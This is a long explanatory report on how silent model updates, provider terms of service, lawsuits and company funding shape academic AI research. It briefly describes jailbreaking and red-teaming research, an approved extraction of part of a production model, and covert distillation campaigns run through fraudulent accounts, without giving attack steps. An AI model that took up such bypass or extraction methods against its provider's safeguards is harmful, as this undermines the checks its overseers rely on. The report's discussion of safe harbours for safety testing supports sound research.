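The debate about silent changes to models goes back to July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each version had a date in its name, but the many people who used the alias "gpt-4" moved from the March version to the June version automatically.

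Chen and his colleagues' most quoted result was that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime dropped from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks without checking any of them. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". In their view, the two versions were equally bad at the task and differed only in their default answer. The code result had a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around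 its code, which stopped the code from running directly, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

When Chen and his colleagues later repeated the prime number test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. Guessing would score about 50%, so this suggests the March version had some ability to identify primes, at least with their prompt. The drop was much smaller than in the first version of the paper, and the two teams never fully agreed on how well the March version could identify primes.

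A change in a model's behaviour can ruin a study even if the model is as capable as ever. Suppose a political scientist has a model label 10,000 speeches as "for" or "against" a policy, and her software reads the first word of each answer. Halfway through, the model starts putting its reasons before the label. It can still classify the speeches just as well, but her software now records the wrong labels. Narayanan and Kapoor, who rightly separate what a model can do from what it does by default, made much the same point about companies that build products on these models, since a change in behaviour can harm the user as much as a loss of ability.

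Later measurements separate real changes from random variation more carefully. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recorded 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 21 months. As a rough estimate, if every endpoint were equally likely to change, a study that used one for a year would have a little over a 40% chance of encountering at least one change. The risk for any particular study could be quite different, because some endpoints may have changed repeatedly and others never. A detected change may also be too small to affect a study's results.

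A dated version should protect against this. OpenAI has said that it doesn't change a dated version in ways that would affect its answers. Angermeir's team wanted to test that promise, but too few of the papers they examined had specified a dated version. The promise also covers only the model itself, and Fable 5's hidden limits showed that a provider can alter the answers without changing the version name.

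Google's handling of retired models creates a different risk, because researchers can easily miss the change even though Google announces it. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A researcher who collected data from September to November would have received answers from both models without an error, and might not have noticed unless she read the release notes. Customers of Google Cloud, the company's business service, usually get an error when a model is retired. The error is a nuisance for a company running a product, but it is better for a researcher because she at least knows when her data collection stopped.

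### Do exact repeats matter?

For many studies, it matters little that nobody can repeat them on the original model, as long as their findings hold on other models. If a way of writing prompts helped only one version of GPT-4 in 2023, few people need to know about it now, and if it also helps today's models, the loss of GPT-4 hardly matters. A hospital that wants to use AI to summarise patient records in 2027 would learn more from a new test of a current model than from an exact repeat of an old study.

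Angermeir and colleagues found that some results got worse when they repeated the translation and summary studies. They therefore reject the argument that newer models always do at least as well, which would make old results the minimum to expect. Their evidence is limited, since they don't know which versions the original studies used and may even have tested older ones. But it is enough to show that an old result can't replace a new test.

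As the Codex case showed, researchers most need the original model when a new test disagrees with the old one. The summary method that no longer helps with Python may never have worked, may have worked only on the earlier version, or may need a different prompt on the later one. Without the original model, researchers can't tell which explanation is correct. That is unfair to the paper's authors if their finding was right, and it leaves any mistake they made unidentified.

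Studies of one model, such as Kirgis and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT, can't be checked on another. A company also has more reason to dispute these studies than any others, and once it has retired the model, outsiders can't run a new experiment to settle the dispute.

Studies that use a model as a tool fall somewhere in between. If a team had GPT-4o label newspaper articles, another team can check a sample of the labels by hand or have a different model label the same articles. If the first team saved GPT-4o's answers, others can also redo the statistics. But without the model, they can't test whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the labels, which is often the first thing a sceptical reader wants to know.

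None of the audits sorted papers in this way, so the share that depended on one particular model is unknown. There is some evidence on how many papers tested more than one model. In Angermeir's sample, 43 of the 85 papers compared several. The medical papers in Wolfrath's audit named an average of 1.7 models each in their abstracts, so at least 29% named only one there, though some of these may mention others elsewhere. Papers that tested only one model give readers no evidence that the result would hold on another, and in many cases that model has been retired.

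## Contracts and lawsuits: what the terms of service forbid researchers to do

Researchers can be forced to give up a study even while a model or platform is still available, because the company's terms forbid part of the work. The main AI companies restrict training new models on their models' answers, running automated tests on their chat apps and getting around safeguards. X and Meta ban automated collection of posts without permission. Companies seem to rarely enforce these rules against researchers, but Facebook banned a New York University team in 2021, and X sued a research group in 2023.

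### What the terms forbid

AI researchers are most likely to run into the competing-model clause, which restricts using a model's answers (its "output") to build another model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, cover individual users outside Europe and prohibit using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. Its terms for teachers, including those in higher education, also contain the ban and make no exception for academic research.

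A separate agreement covers OpenAI's API. The May 2025 version banned competing models but let customers train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute or sell those models. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version in force since 1 January 2026, so a lab should check whether it keeps the exception.

Anthropic is stricter. Its current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, prohibits using output to train any AI model "without prior authorization from Anthropic", even one that doesn't compete with Claude. The *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API and which ConductAtlas dates to 17 June 2025, mention only competing models, but API customers must also follow the Usage Policy.

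The difference matters for a common method in social science. Researchers have a language model label a few thousand texts, then train a small, cheap classifier on those labels to label the rest. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed this if the lab kept the classifier to itself. Anthropic's policy, read literally, requires the lab to ask Anthropic for permission first.

In April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited users from developing competing models and from trying to extract or replicate any part of Google's models. ConductAtlas still lists both bans in its summary of the terms. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* lists six versions from 2025, two of them ten days apart, so a year-long study may run under several sets of rules.

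In June 2026, Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* also barred customers from disclosing output from these unfinished products to third parties without written permission, which includes quoting a model's answers in a published paper. The rule has exceptions for certain models used through Google's business platform, so whether a researcher needs permission depends on both the model and the service.

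Other clauses limit how researchers can test the products that the public uses. OpenAI prohibits extracting output from ChatGPT automatically, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, prohibit bots and scripts unless they use an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits them. But Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved differently in the chat window and through the API. So without permission, a researcher who wants to know what ordinary users see has to type the prompts by hand, which means 1,120 messages for an experiment as large as theirs.

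Safety researchers conflict more directly with the terms of service, since part of their job is testing whether users can prompt a model to give dangerous help. OpenAI bans bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its authorisation. Anthropic's rules on hacking allow security research that a system's owner has approved, but this exemption doesn't cover jailbreaking Claude. Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards.

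Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also announced a rule against abusing its models, and the policy itself prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards them. That might worry psychologists who study how models respond to insults or threats. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that the rule doesn't apply to model research, although the clause doesn't mention research.

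A company's permission can make an otherwise forbidden study possible. OpenAI bans reverse engineering, including attempts to extract a model's parameters. But it approved in advance an extraction by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), who recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI later changed its API to make the attack harder. The company had a clear interest in that study because it exposed a weakness that rivals could exploit, but it has less reason to approve a study that would only embarrass it.

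X's current terms, in force since 15 January 2026, prohibit scraping (collecting posts automatically from the website) without written consent. They also set damages in advance at $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views or requests more than a million in 24 hours. A researcher who scraped 3 million posts in a day would owe $45,000, three times what X charges for the same number of posts through its API. X introduced this clause in November 2024.

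Meta's terms of 1 January 2025 prohibit automated data collection without permission, even by people who aren't logged in. A year earlier, in Meta's case against the data company Bright Data, a federal judge ruled that Facebook's previous terms did not bar scraping public pages while logged out.

### What a researcher can do about a ban

Anthropic can suspend API customers as soon as it reasonably believes they have broken its rules, and promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice. It can also end the contract for no reason with 30 days' notice. OpenAI lets individual users appeal a suspension, but its terms for them set no deadline for a decision, so a successful appeal could come too late for a doctoral student in the last month of data collection.

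Anthropic prohibits customers from giving access to anyone it has previously banned. If it suspends one member of a lab by mistake, her colleagues can't let her use their account while she appeals.

The contracts offer little compensation. Anthropic excludes liability for lost data and limits most other claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A lab that spent $2,000 on the API in that period and lost a $300,000 project could recover at most $2,000, normally through private arbitration. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had a similar limit. It also prevented both sides from claiming indirect losses, such as lost profits, except that OpenAI could claim them from customers who broke its use restrictions.

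### Testing whether one model inherits another's bias

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a small model picks up gender bias from a closed model. The researchers plan to collect 20,000 pieces of career advice from the closed model, using requests that differ only in the name of the person asking. They would then train an open-weight model on the answers, compare it with a copy that hasn't been trained on them, and publish the answers and the trained model.

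In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that one model can acquire another's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. Many companies train models partly on other models' output, so a bias could spread without anyone intending it.

| Closed model from | Clause that applies | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No competing models; the May 2025 exception covers classifiers but not a model that writes advice | Ask whether a small research model competes, or train a private classifier instead |
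| Anthropic | No training of any AI model without authorisation | Get written permission before collecting answers |
| Google | No competing models and no replicating its models | Ask for permission, and avoid preview products that restrict publication |

The team could reasonably argue that its model doesn't compete with ChatGPT, because nobody would pay to use it. But the model writes general text, as ChatGPT does, and anyone could download it once the team published it. A university lawyer would probably tell the researchers to ask OpenAI for permission, and waiting for an answer might delay the study even if the company agreed.

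Training a classifier would fit OpenAI's exception better. The classifier might label job applicants as suitable or unsuitable, and the team could test whether the labels changed with the applicant's name. But the exception did not allow the team to distribute the classifier, so other researchers could not examine it. They would have to repeat the training, possibly after OpenAI had retired the original model.

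OpenAI's exception also let customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service, which Cloud and colleagues did for some of their experiments. But OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning, so a study that the contract permits may no longer be technically possible.

The researchers could also collect the answers from an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, lets people train other models on Llama's output, but anyone who distributes such a model must start its name with "Llama". The study could then show that bias passes from one model to another, but not how much bias passes from Claude or ChatGPT.

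Some researchers have gone ahead despite the terms. In March 2023 a Stanford team trained Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. The team released the data for non-commercial use only, partly because of OpenAI's terms. OpenAI took no public action against the team, and many academics have since trained models in similar ways. The risk of a lawsuit therefore seems low. But OpenAI states that not enforcing a rule doesn't waive its right to enforce it later, so a lab can't count on the same tolerance throughout a three-year project.

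### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

The best-known ban of academics involved the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising run by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The researchers could then check whether Facebook's public archive of political ads was complete and study how advertisers chose their audiences.

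Facebook ordered the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts, apps and pages. Edelson said this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project, including some studying vaccine misinformation.

Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required the company to protect users' privacy. The researchers said these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect volunteers' personal posts or information about their friends.

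Two days after the ban, the FTC wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had a duty to protect its users, but that duty did not require the ban. The browser extension kept working because it ran on volunteers' own computers. Facebook could more easily cut off researchers who used its official tools.

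### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

On 31 July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. X claimed that the centre had broken the platform's terms of service by scraping posts, and had used another organisation's login to access data held by Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. X demanded tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost because of the reports.

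Judge Charles Breyer, in San Francisco, dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for advertisers' reactions to the reports, but it had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. It also had not shown that the scraping itself caused the losses. X appealed.

The ruling gives critics of a platform some protection, but it does not establish that researchers may scrape. X later added a clause that fixes damages in advance. Where it applies, X doesn't have to prove how much the scraping cost it, which was part of its difficulty in this case. Courts can refuse to enforce such a sum if they consider it a penalty rather than a fair estimate of the harm. The clause would not have applied to the centre, because the centre scraped fewer than 10,000 posts for the report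 at issue.

X's terms now send most disputes to courts in Texas. California has a strong law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, which helped the centre get X's lawsuit dismissed early. In Texas, however, a federal judge declined in August 2024 to dismiss X's suit against Media Matters, a watchdog group that had reported on ads appearing beside extremist posts.

Researchers who break a website's terms are now less likely to face criminal charges in the United States, because the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Companies can still sue for breach of contract, and even a weak case can be expensive for a small organisation to fight.

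AI companies have less of a record of taking legal action against researchers. The image generator Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he tested whether it would reproduce scenes from copyrighted films. Providers can also enforce their rules through software, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's hidden limits, and researchers restricted this way may have no ban to appeal.

### Evidence that the terms deter research

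In the September 2023 survey, 62% of the researchers who responded said they were afraid of legal action. But X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate only weeks earlier, and no survey had asked the same people before the lawsuit, so their answers cannot be compared with earlier ones. Researchers who worry about legal action also do not necessarily abandon their studies.

At least one project stopped under legal pressure over a platform's terms, without a court case or an account ban. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, had about 1,500 volunteers who let it record what appeared in their Instagram feeds to study which posts the platform favoured. In 2021, Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group that the project broke its terms. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July because it did not think it could afford a legal fight. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

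No one seems to have measured how often this happens. A fall in the number of large scraped datasets after X introduced fixed damages in November 2024 would be hard to interpret, because it could also reflect X's API price increase the year before or researchers no longer saying how they got their data.

For AI models, most of the evidence concerns the rules rather than how researchers responded to them. Abraham and Bucknall counted the providers that restrict benchmarking, but not the academics who dropped a comparison as a result. Many papers on jailbreaking are still published, so the terms don't deter everyone. They may have more effect on researchers who are new to the field or whose universities are cautious.

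A better test would be to give researchers the same study proposal with randomly assigned terms and ask whether they would go ahead. Their stated intentions would still be weaker evidence than their behaviour. University lawyers could provide more concrete evidence by publishing how many proposals they had blocked or changed because of a company's terms.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

In August 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to change its terms to protect journalists and researchers who collected public data automatically or used temporary research accounts. Facebook would not sue them or suspend their accounts if they worked in the public interest, protected people's privacy and misled users no more than necessary. The company did not adopt the proposal, which would probably have protected the Ad Observatory three years later.

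*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI. Red teaming means trying to make a system behave badly to find its weaknesses. The paper proposes that companies commit to both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted rules for testing and reporting flaws. The technical one would protect them from losing their accounts, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

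Both commitments are necessary, because a promise not to sue is of limited use to researchers if an automated filter closes their account halfway through an experiment. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed a letter supporting the proposal. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how many people had lost access.

The follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), deals with what happens after an outsider finds a flaw. It proposes a standard reporting form, company programmes that accept reports and protect the people who make them, and a central body to pass reports on to everyone affected. The central body matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. At present, a researcher might have to contact each company separately, and one might welcome the report while another treats the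 same test as a breach of its terms.

By late 2026, companies had adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic has a public policy for reporting security vulnerabilities and pays for some reports through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with security researchers. The rewards cover weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers as well as ordinary software bugs. Anthropic also states in its Usage Policy that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI and Google also run reward programmes for certain flaws.

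These programmes mostly help people who find security problems. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives women worse career advice may be able to report it by email, but has no promise that the company will leave her account open. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms contain no general safe harbour for independent research. Among the platforms, X has made its terms stricter by adding fixed damages.

### Whether narrower clauses would protect the companies

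Companies have good reasons for some of these rules, and the reason AI providers now stress most is preventing copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that rivals cheaply copy its models' abilities and then release the results without equally strong safeguards. It reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data these rivals collect by 90% to 99%.

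The Usage Policy covers much more than distillation attacks, which Anthropic describes as covert, "industrial-scale" campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 such accounts. The bias study would collect 20,000 answers, about an eighth of one percent of that total, and the researchers would use their own names.

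But simply limiting the number of answers wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek, one of the three companies. That is less than eight times as many as the bias study needs, so a few labs working together could collect as much. Publishing the data is also a risk, because a company that would never get permission to collect answers could download them from a university's website.

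A workable exception could let a named university team train a non-commercial model on a limited number of answers if it shared the data and the trained model only with other approved researchers. The results would be harder to check than if the team published everything openly, but far easier than if nobody could run the study. Companies have shown they can draft narrower rules. In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the covered services to develop any machine learning model, whereas its later Gemini API terms barred only competing models. OpenAI has drafted a still narrower provision, an exception for classifiers.

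Privacy rules could also be more precise. A platform could allow researchers to collect public ads while prohibiting them from gathering private messages or selling personal data. The exception should depend on what data researchers collect and how they store it, not just on whether they work for a university, because the researcher whose quiz supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook data worked for one.

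Misuse is the hardest problem to solve by rewriting a clause, because an attacker and a safety researcher may send a model exactly the same prompt, and the attacker can claim to be doing research. Companies therefore have reason to check who people are before loosening a safeguard, as Anthropic does in its verification programmes. But a company that chooses its own testers can turn away its critics, so Longpre and colleagues suggest giving an independent body a role in approving testers.

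## Studies of company money: does it change what is researched and found?

AI companies also support academic research directly, through free subscriptions, credits and grants. In 2026 the largest of them began offering this support to tens of thousands of researchers at once. This support could affect which questions researchers choose, what they find, and whether they tell readers who helped pay. The evidence is strongest on which topics researchers choose and on undisclosed ties, and much weaker on whether AI companies' money changes findings.

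### Free access for researchers

OpenAI opened the largest programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, on 29 July 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised 100,000 people free access through 2027, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. The commitment also includes $50 million for research institutions through the NextGenAI initiative. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the first awards were worth roughly as much as a year of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month. At that price, 100,000 accounts would cost $240 million for a year. If OpenAI counts them at list price, much of its commitment may be free use of its own product.

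By 10 August, OpenAI had received over 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 people, more than it had places for, and it decided to pick the first 10,000 users by lottery. In November it raised its target to 200,000 people and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Each new grant covers three people, whereas a summer award could cover five, and provides ChatGPT Plus, a more basic plan.

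The main programmes differ in what they offer and to whom:

| Programme | What researchers get | Who can apply | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (November terms) | Three ChatGPT Plus seats | Faculty and postdocs in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science or engineering | Up to 12 months |
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Academics and non-profits studying AI's risks, effects and responsible use | 12 months |
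| Anthropic, Team plan for scientists | Up to 25 seats, free or $15 a month each | Heads of academic and non-profit labs, mostly in the same fields | 12 months |
| Google, Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher rate limits | Academic staff and PhD students | At Google's discretion |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists seven eligible fields, none of them a social science. A sociologist who studies how chatbots affect their users doesn't qualify for the free seats, though a chemist who uses ChatGPT to plan experiments does. The sociologist could apply for API credits instead. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews proposals four times a year and checks whether they fit its research priorities. If she changes university, she loses the credits and has to apply again. Neither programme gives AI researchers the model weights that many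 of them ask for.

Anthropic decides who is eligible for its plan "in its sole discretion", according to its *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). It can close the offer at any time, but labs that have already joined normally keep their price for the full 12 months. A lab that doesn't use Claude for 90 days can lose the discount, and requests that Claude refuses don't count as use. After a year, the plan renews automatically at whatever price Anthropic then charges. University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* estimates that a ten-person lab saves about $2,400 a year, so its yearly costs could rise by roughly that much when the discount ends.

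The free seats are more useful for writing, coding and reading papers than for large experiments, which usually need an API. A lab on Anthropic's plan gets at most $500 a month in API credits, according to Anthropic. At the prices Meher reported, a month's credits would pay for 5 to 29 passes over his dataset of 170,000 terrorist attacks. For bigger projects, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* invites any researcher to apply for up to $50,000 in credits. When the company announced this in August, it still limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models.

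Google's offers are smaller or more selective. It has promised up to 200 European scientists access to its most advanced models and a total of $3 million in computing credits, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026). That averages $15,000 each if all 200 take part. Its Gemini Academic Program, described in Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, is open to all disciplines but lists preferred topics, including benchmarks and rare diseases.

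OpenAI and Anthropic don't train their models on participants' data by default. But OpenAI reserves the right to study how its participants use ChatGPT, combine this with public data and publish the totals. The programme therefore gives OpenAI evidence about the value of its own product. It may also bring in customers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) points out that if a few people in a department start using ChatGPT, their colleagues may follow and pay for it.

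### University contracts and lock-in

Universities also buy access for everyone on campus. California State University will pay OpenAI $13 million a year for three years, according to EdSource's *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI* (2026). The university has more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, so this comes to about $24 per person a year. The yearly cost is about 15% higher than under the previous contract, which cost $17 million for 18 months.

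The University of California signed a one-year, $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. It runs until 1 December 2027 and includes training for researchers in checking work done by AI. Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) reports that the university's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, learned of the final decision an hour before the public did. The University of Colorado pays $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users under a three-year deal, but its central office is covering the cost for only the first year, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026).

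These contracts create a different kind of dependence from a grant. A university that pays OpenAI has no need to please it, but may find it hard to leave. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, describes how staff build custom assistants inside one company's product, then connect that product to other university systems. After a few years, changing provider means rebuilding all of that work. A research group that stores its prompts, files and analysis scripts in the same product has the same problem on a smaller scale.

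The terms can change at each renewal. The University of California, Davis negotiated a 40% price cut for its ChatGPT accounts, to $144 a year. But the university's *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* also announced daily usage limits. That exchange would suit someone who uses ChatGPT for occasional emails better than a researcher who uses it heavily for a week before a deadline.

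Smith recommends that universities run their own system for logins, data access and privacy, and connect interchangeable models to it. UNSW Sydney is developing a service that offers several models alongside its ChatGPT accounts for more than 80,000 people. California's community colleges and the University of California are discussing larger AI systems of their own, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

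Many faculty at California State opposed renewing the ChatGPT contract, mainly because of its cost and because they consider ChatGPT unreliable for teaching. In *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism*, Lincoln and Kenney (2026) also point out that the university has no system-wide policy on using ChatGPT in research. Two professors who support the contract, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, argue that without it people would put sensitive data into less secure accounts. Their argument is particularly strong for research, because academics who already use chatbots for interview transcripts or unpublished results are unlikely to stop if the university cancels the contract.

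### How many academics have ties to companies

Most studies of company money count ties between academics and industry without testing their effects. The best known is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which examined tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those with traceable funding, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company, as had 58% of those who worked on AI ethics. Counting earlier jobs and student fellowships raised these shares to 84% and 97%.

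The higher figures define a tie so loosely that a professor who did an internship at IBM fifteen years ago counts the same as one whose lab depends on Google grants. All four departments are also among the richest and best connected in the world, and the study couldn't trace the funding of many of their professors. It does show that a university looking for an AI ethics expert with no industry connection would have found very few in those departments.

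*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. It also found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. These trends affect even academics who take no company money, because they increasingly have to study models that companies built.

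*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the industry-funded share rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. These figures are much lower than Abdalla's but compatible with them, because this study counts papers with recorded company funding, while Abdalla's counts professors who have ever had a company connection.

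Gnewuch and colleagues also found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. Companies may be good at picking strong researchers, or their money may pay for the computing power needed for impressive results. Either way, industry-funded work reaches more readers than its share of papers would suggest.

### Choice of topic

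Companies influence research topics most openly when they decide who is eligible for support. OpenAI has told scientists that its strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". That may be largely true within the seven fields, but choosing those fields favoured some problems over others. The programme will make it cheaper to do chemistry with ChatGPT but won't change the cost of studying ChatGPT's effects on society, so over time it should lead to more research of the first kind.

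*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies focused increasingly on testing and alignment before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. The companies' own employees did most of this work, so it offers some evidence of what companies study when they set the agenda, but doesn't show whether academics who take their money follow the same pattern.

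Research on social media provides a closer test. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined social media papers in top journals. About half had at least one author with an industry tie that journals would normally expect to see disclosed, such as earlier funding, employment or collaboration. Papers with ties were less likely to focus on the effects of features that shape a whole platform. A company has reason to prefer this, because it may have to change its product if a study finds that the ranking system spreads false stories, whereas if a small group of users spreads most of them, the obvious remedy is to deal with those users.

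This is still a correlation. Psychologists who study individual behaviour may find it easier to work with a platform because their experiments need its users, while researchers who study platform design may never have wanted a partnership. The ties also came from a fairly small group of scientists with long-standing industry relationships, so the result may reflect their particular interests.

### Direction of findings

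The best evidence that sponsors affect results comes from medicine. A Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), combined papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

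The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. The bias probably came from decisions that these checks miss. For example, a company can test its drug against a low dose of a rival's, or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives, some sponsored by the drug's maker and some not. This addresses the objection that companies might sponsor trials only of their best drugs. The same drug looked about a third more effective when its maker paid for the trial. Unpublished results explained roughly half of the difference, and the gap shrank after trials had to be registered in advance.

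No one seems to have done a comparable review of AI research. The same tricks would work, since an evaluator can compare a new model with an outdated rival, choose a benchmark that suits it, or leave out the runs that went badly. But the medical results apply to only part of the research AI companies support. A drug company's trial tests the drug it sells, while a physicist with a free Claude subscription publishes results about physics, and Anthropic has little interest in what they show.

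The comparison fits better when the sponsored research is about AI's usefulness. Participants in OpenAI's summer pilot estimated in a company survey that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). They had applied for a free product and were now judging it for the company that gave it to them. Even if they had no wish to please OpenAI, people estimate such savings badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is little reason to think that people's estimates have improved too.

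### Silence about the funder

Readers can allow for a sponsor's influence only if they know about the sponsor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors had left most of their industry ties out of their papers. Undisclosed ties were also common among the reviewers and editors who handled the papers. Some omissions are probably innocent, because journals differ on how far back authors must disclose ties, and an author may not think a grant for one project is relevant to another.

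An older and more partisan report found a similar problem in research on technology policy. *Google Academics Inc.* (Google Transparency Project, 2017) listed 329 papers with funding links to Google and reported that about two-thirds of them didn't mention those links. Many of the links were indirect, through an author's institution. About a quarter of authors whom Google had funded directly didn't disclose the funding. The group behind the report had received money from Oracle, a rival that was suing Google at the time.

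Free subscriptions could make disclosure worse, because many researchers may not think of them as funding. A ChatGPT account has no grant number, and the university's research office may never hear of it. Five people on OpenAI's summer terms received accounts together worth about $12,000 a year at list price, more than many small grants. Journals could solve most of this problem by asking authors to name any free or discounted AI access they used. This disclosure would matter most in papers that evaluate the donor's model.

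### Influence or selection

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, half of whom tend to write favourably about AI companies and half critically. A company funds 20 of them, 18 from the favourable half. If nobody changes their mind, 90% of the funded researchers will write favourably, compared with 40% of the other 80. A study comparing the two groups would find a large difference even though the money had influenced nobody.

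But the money could still change the literature. If each funded researcher can now publish two papers a year and everyone else publishes one, the field produces 68 favourable papers out of 120, or 57% instead of 50%. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used a mathematical model to make this point about medicine. A company can shift what a field believes just by supporting scientists whose methods already tend to give the results it wants, even if all of those scientists are honest.

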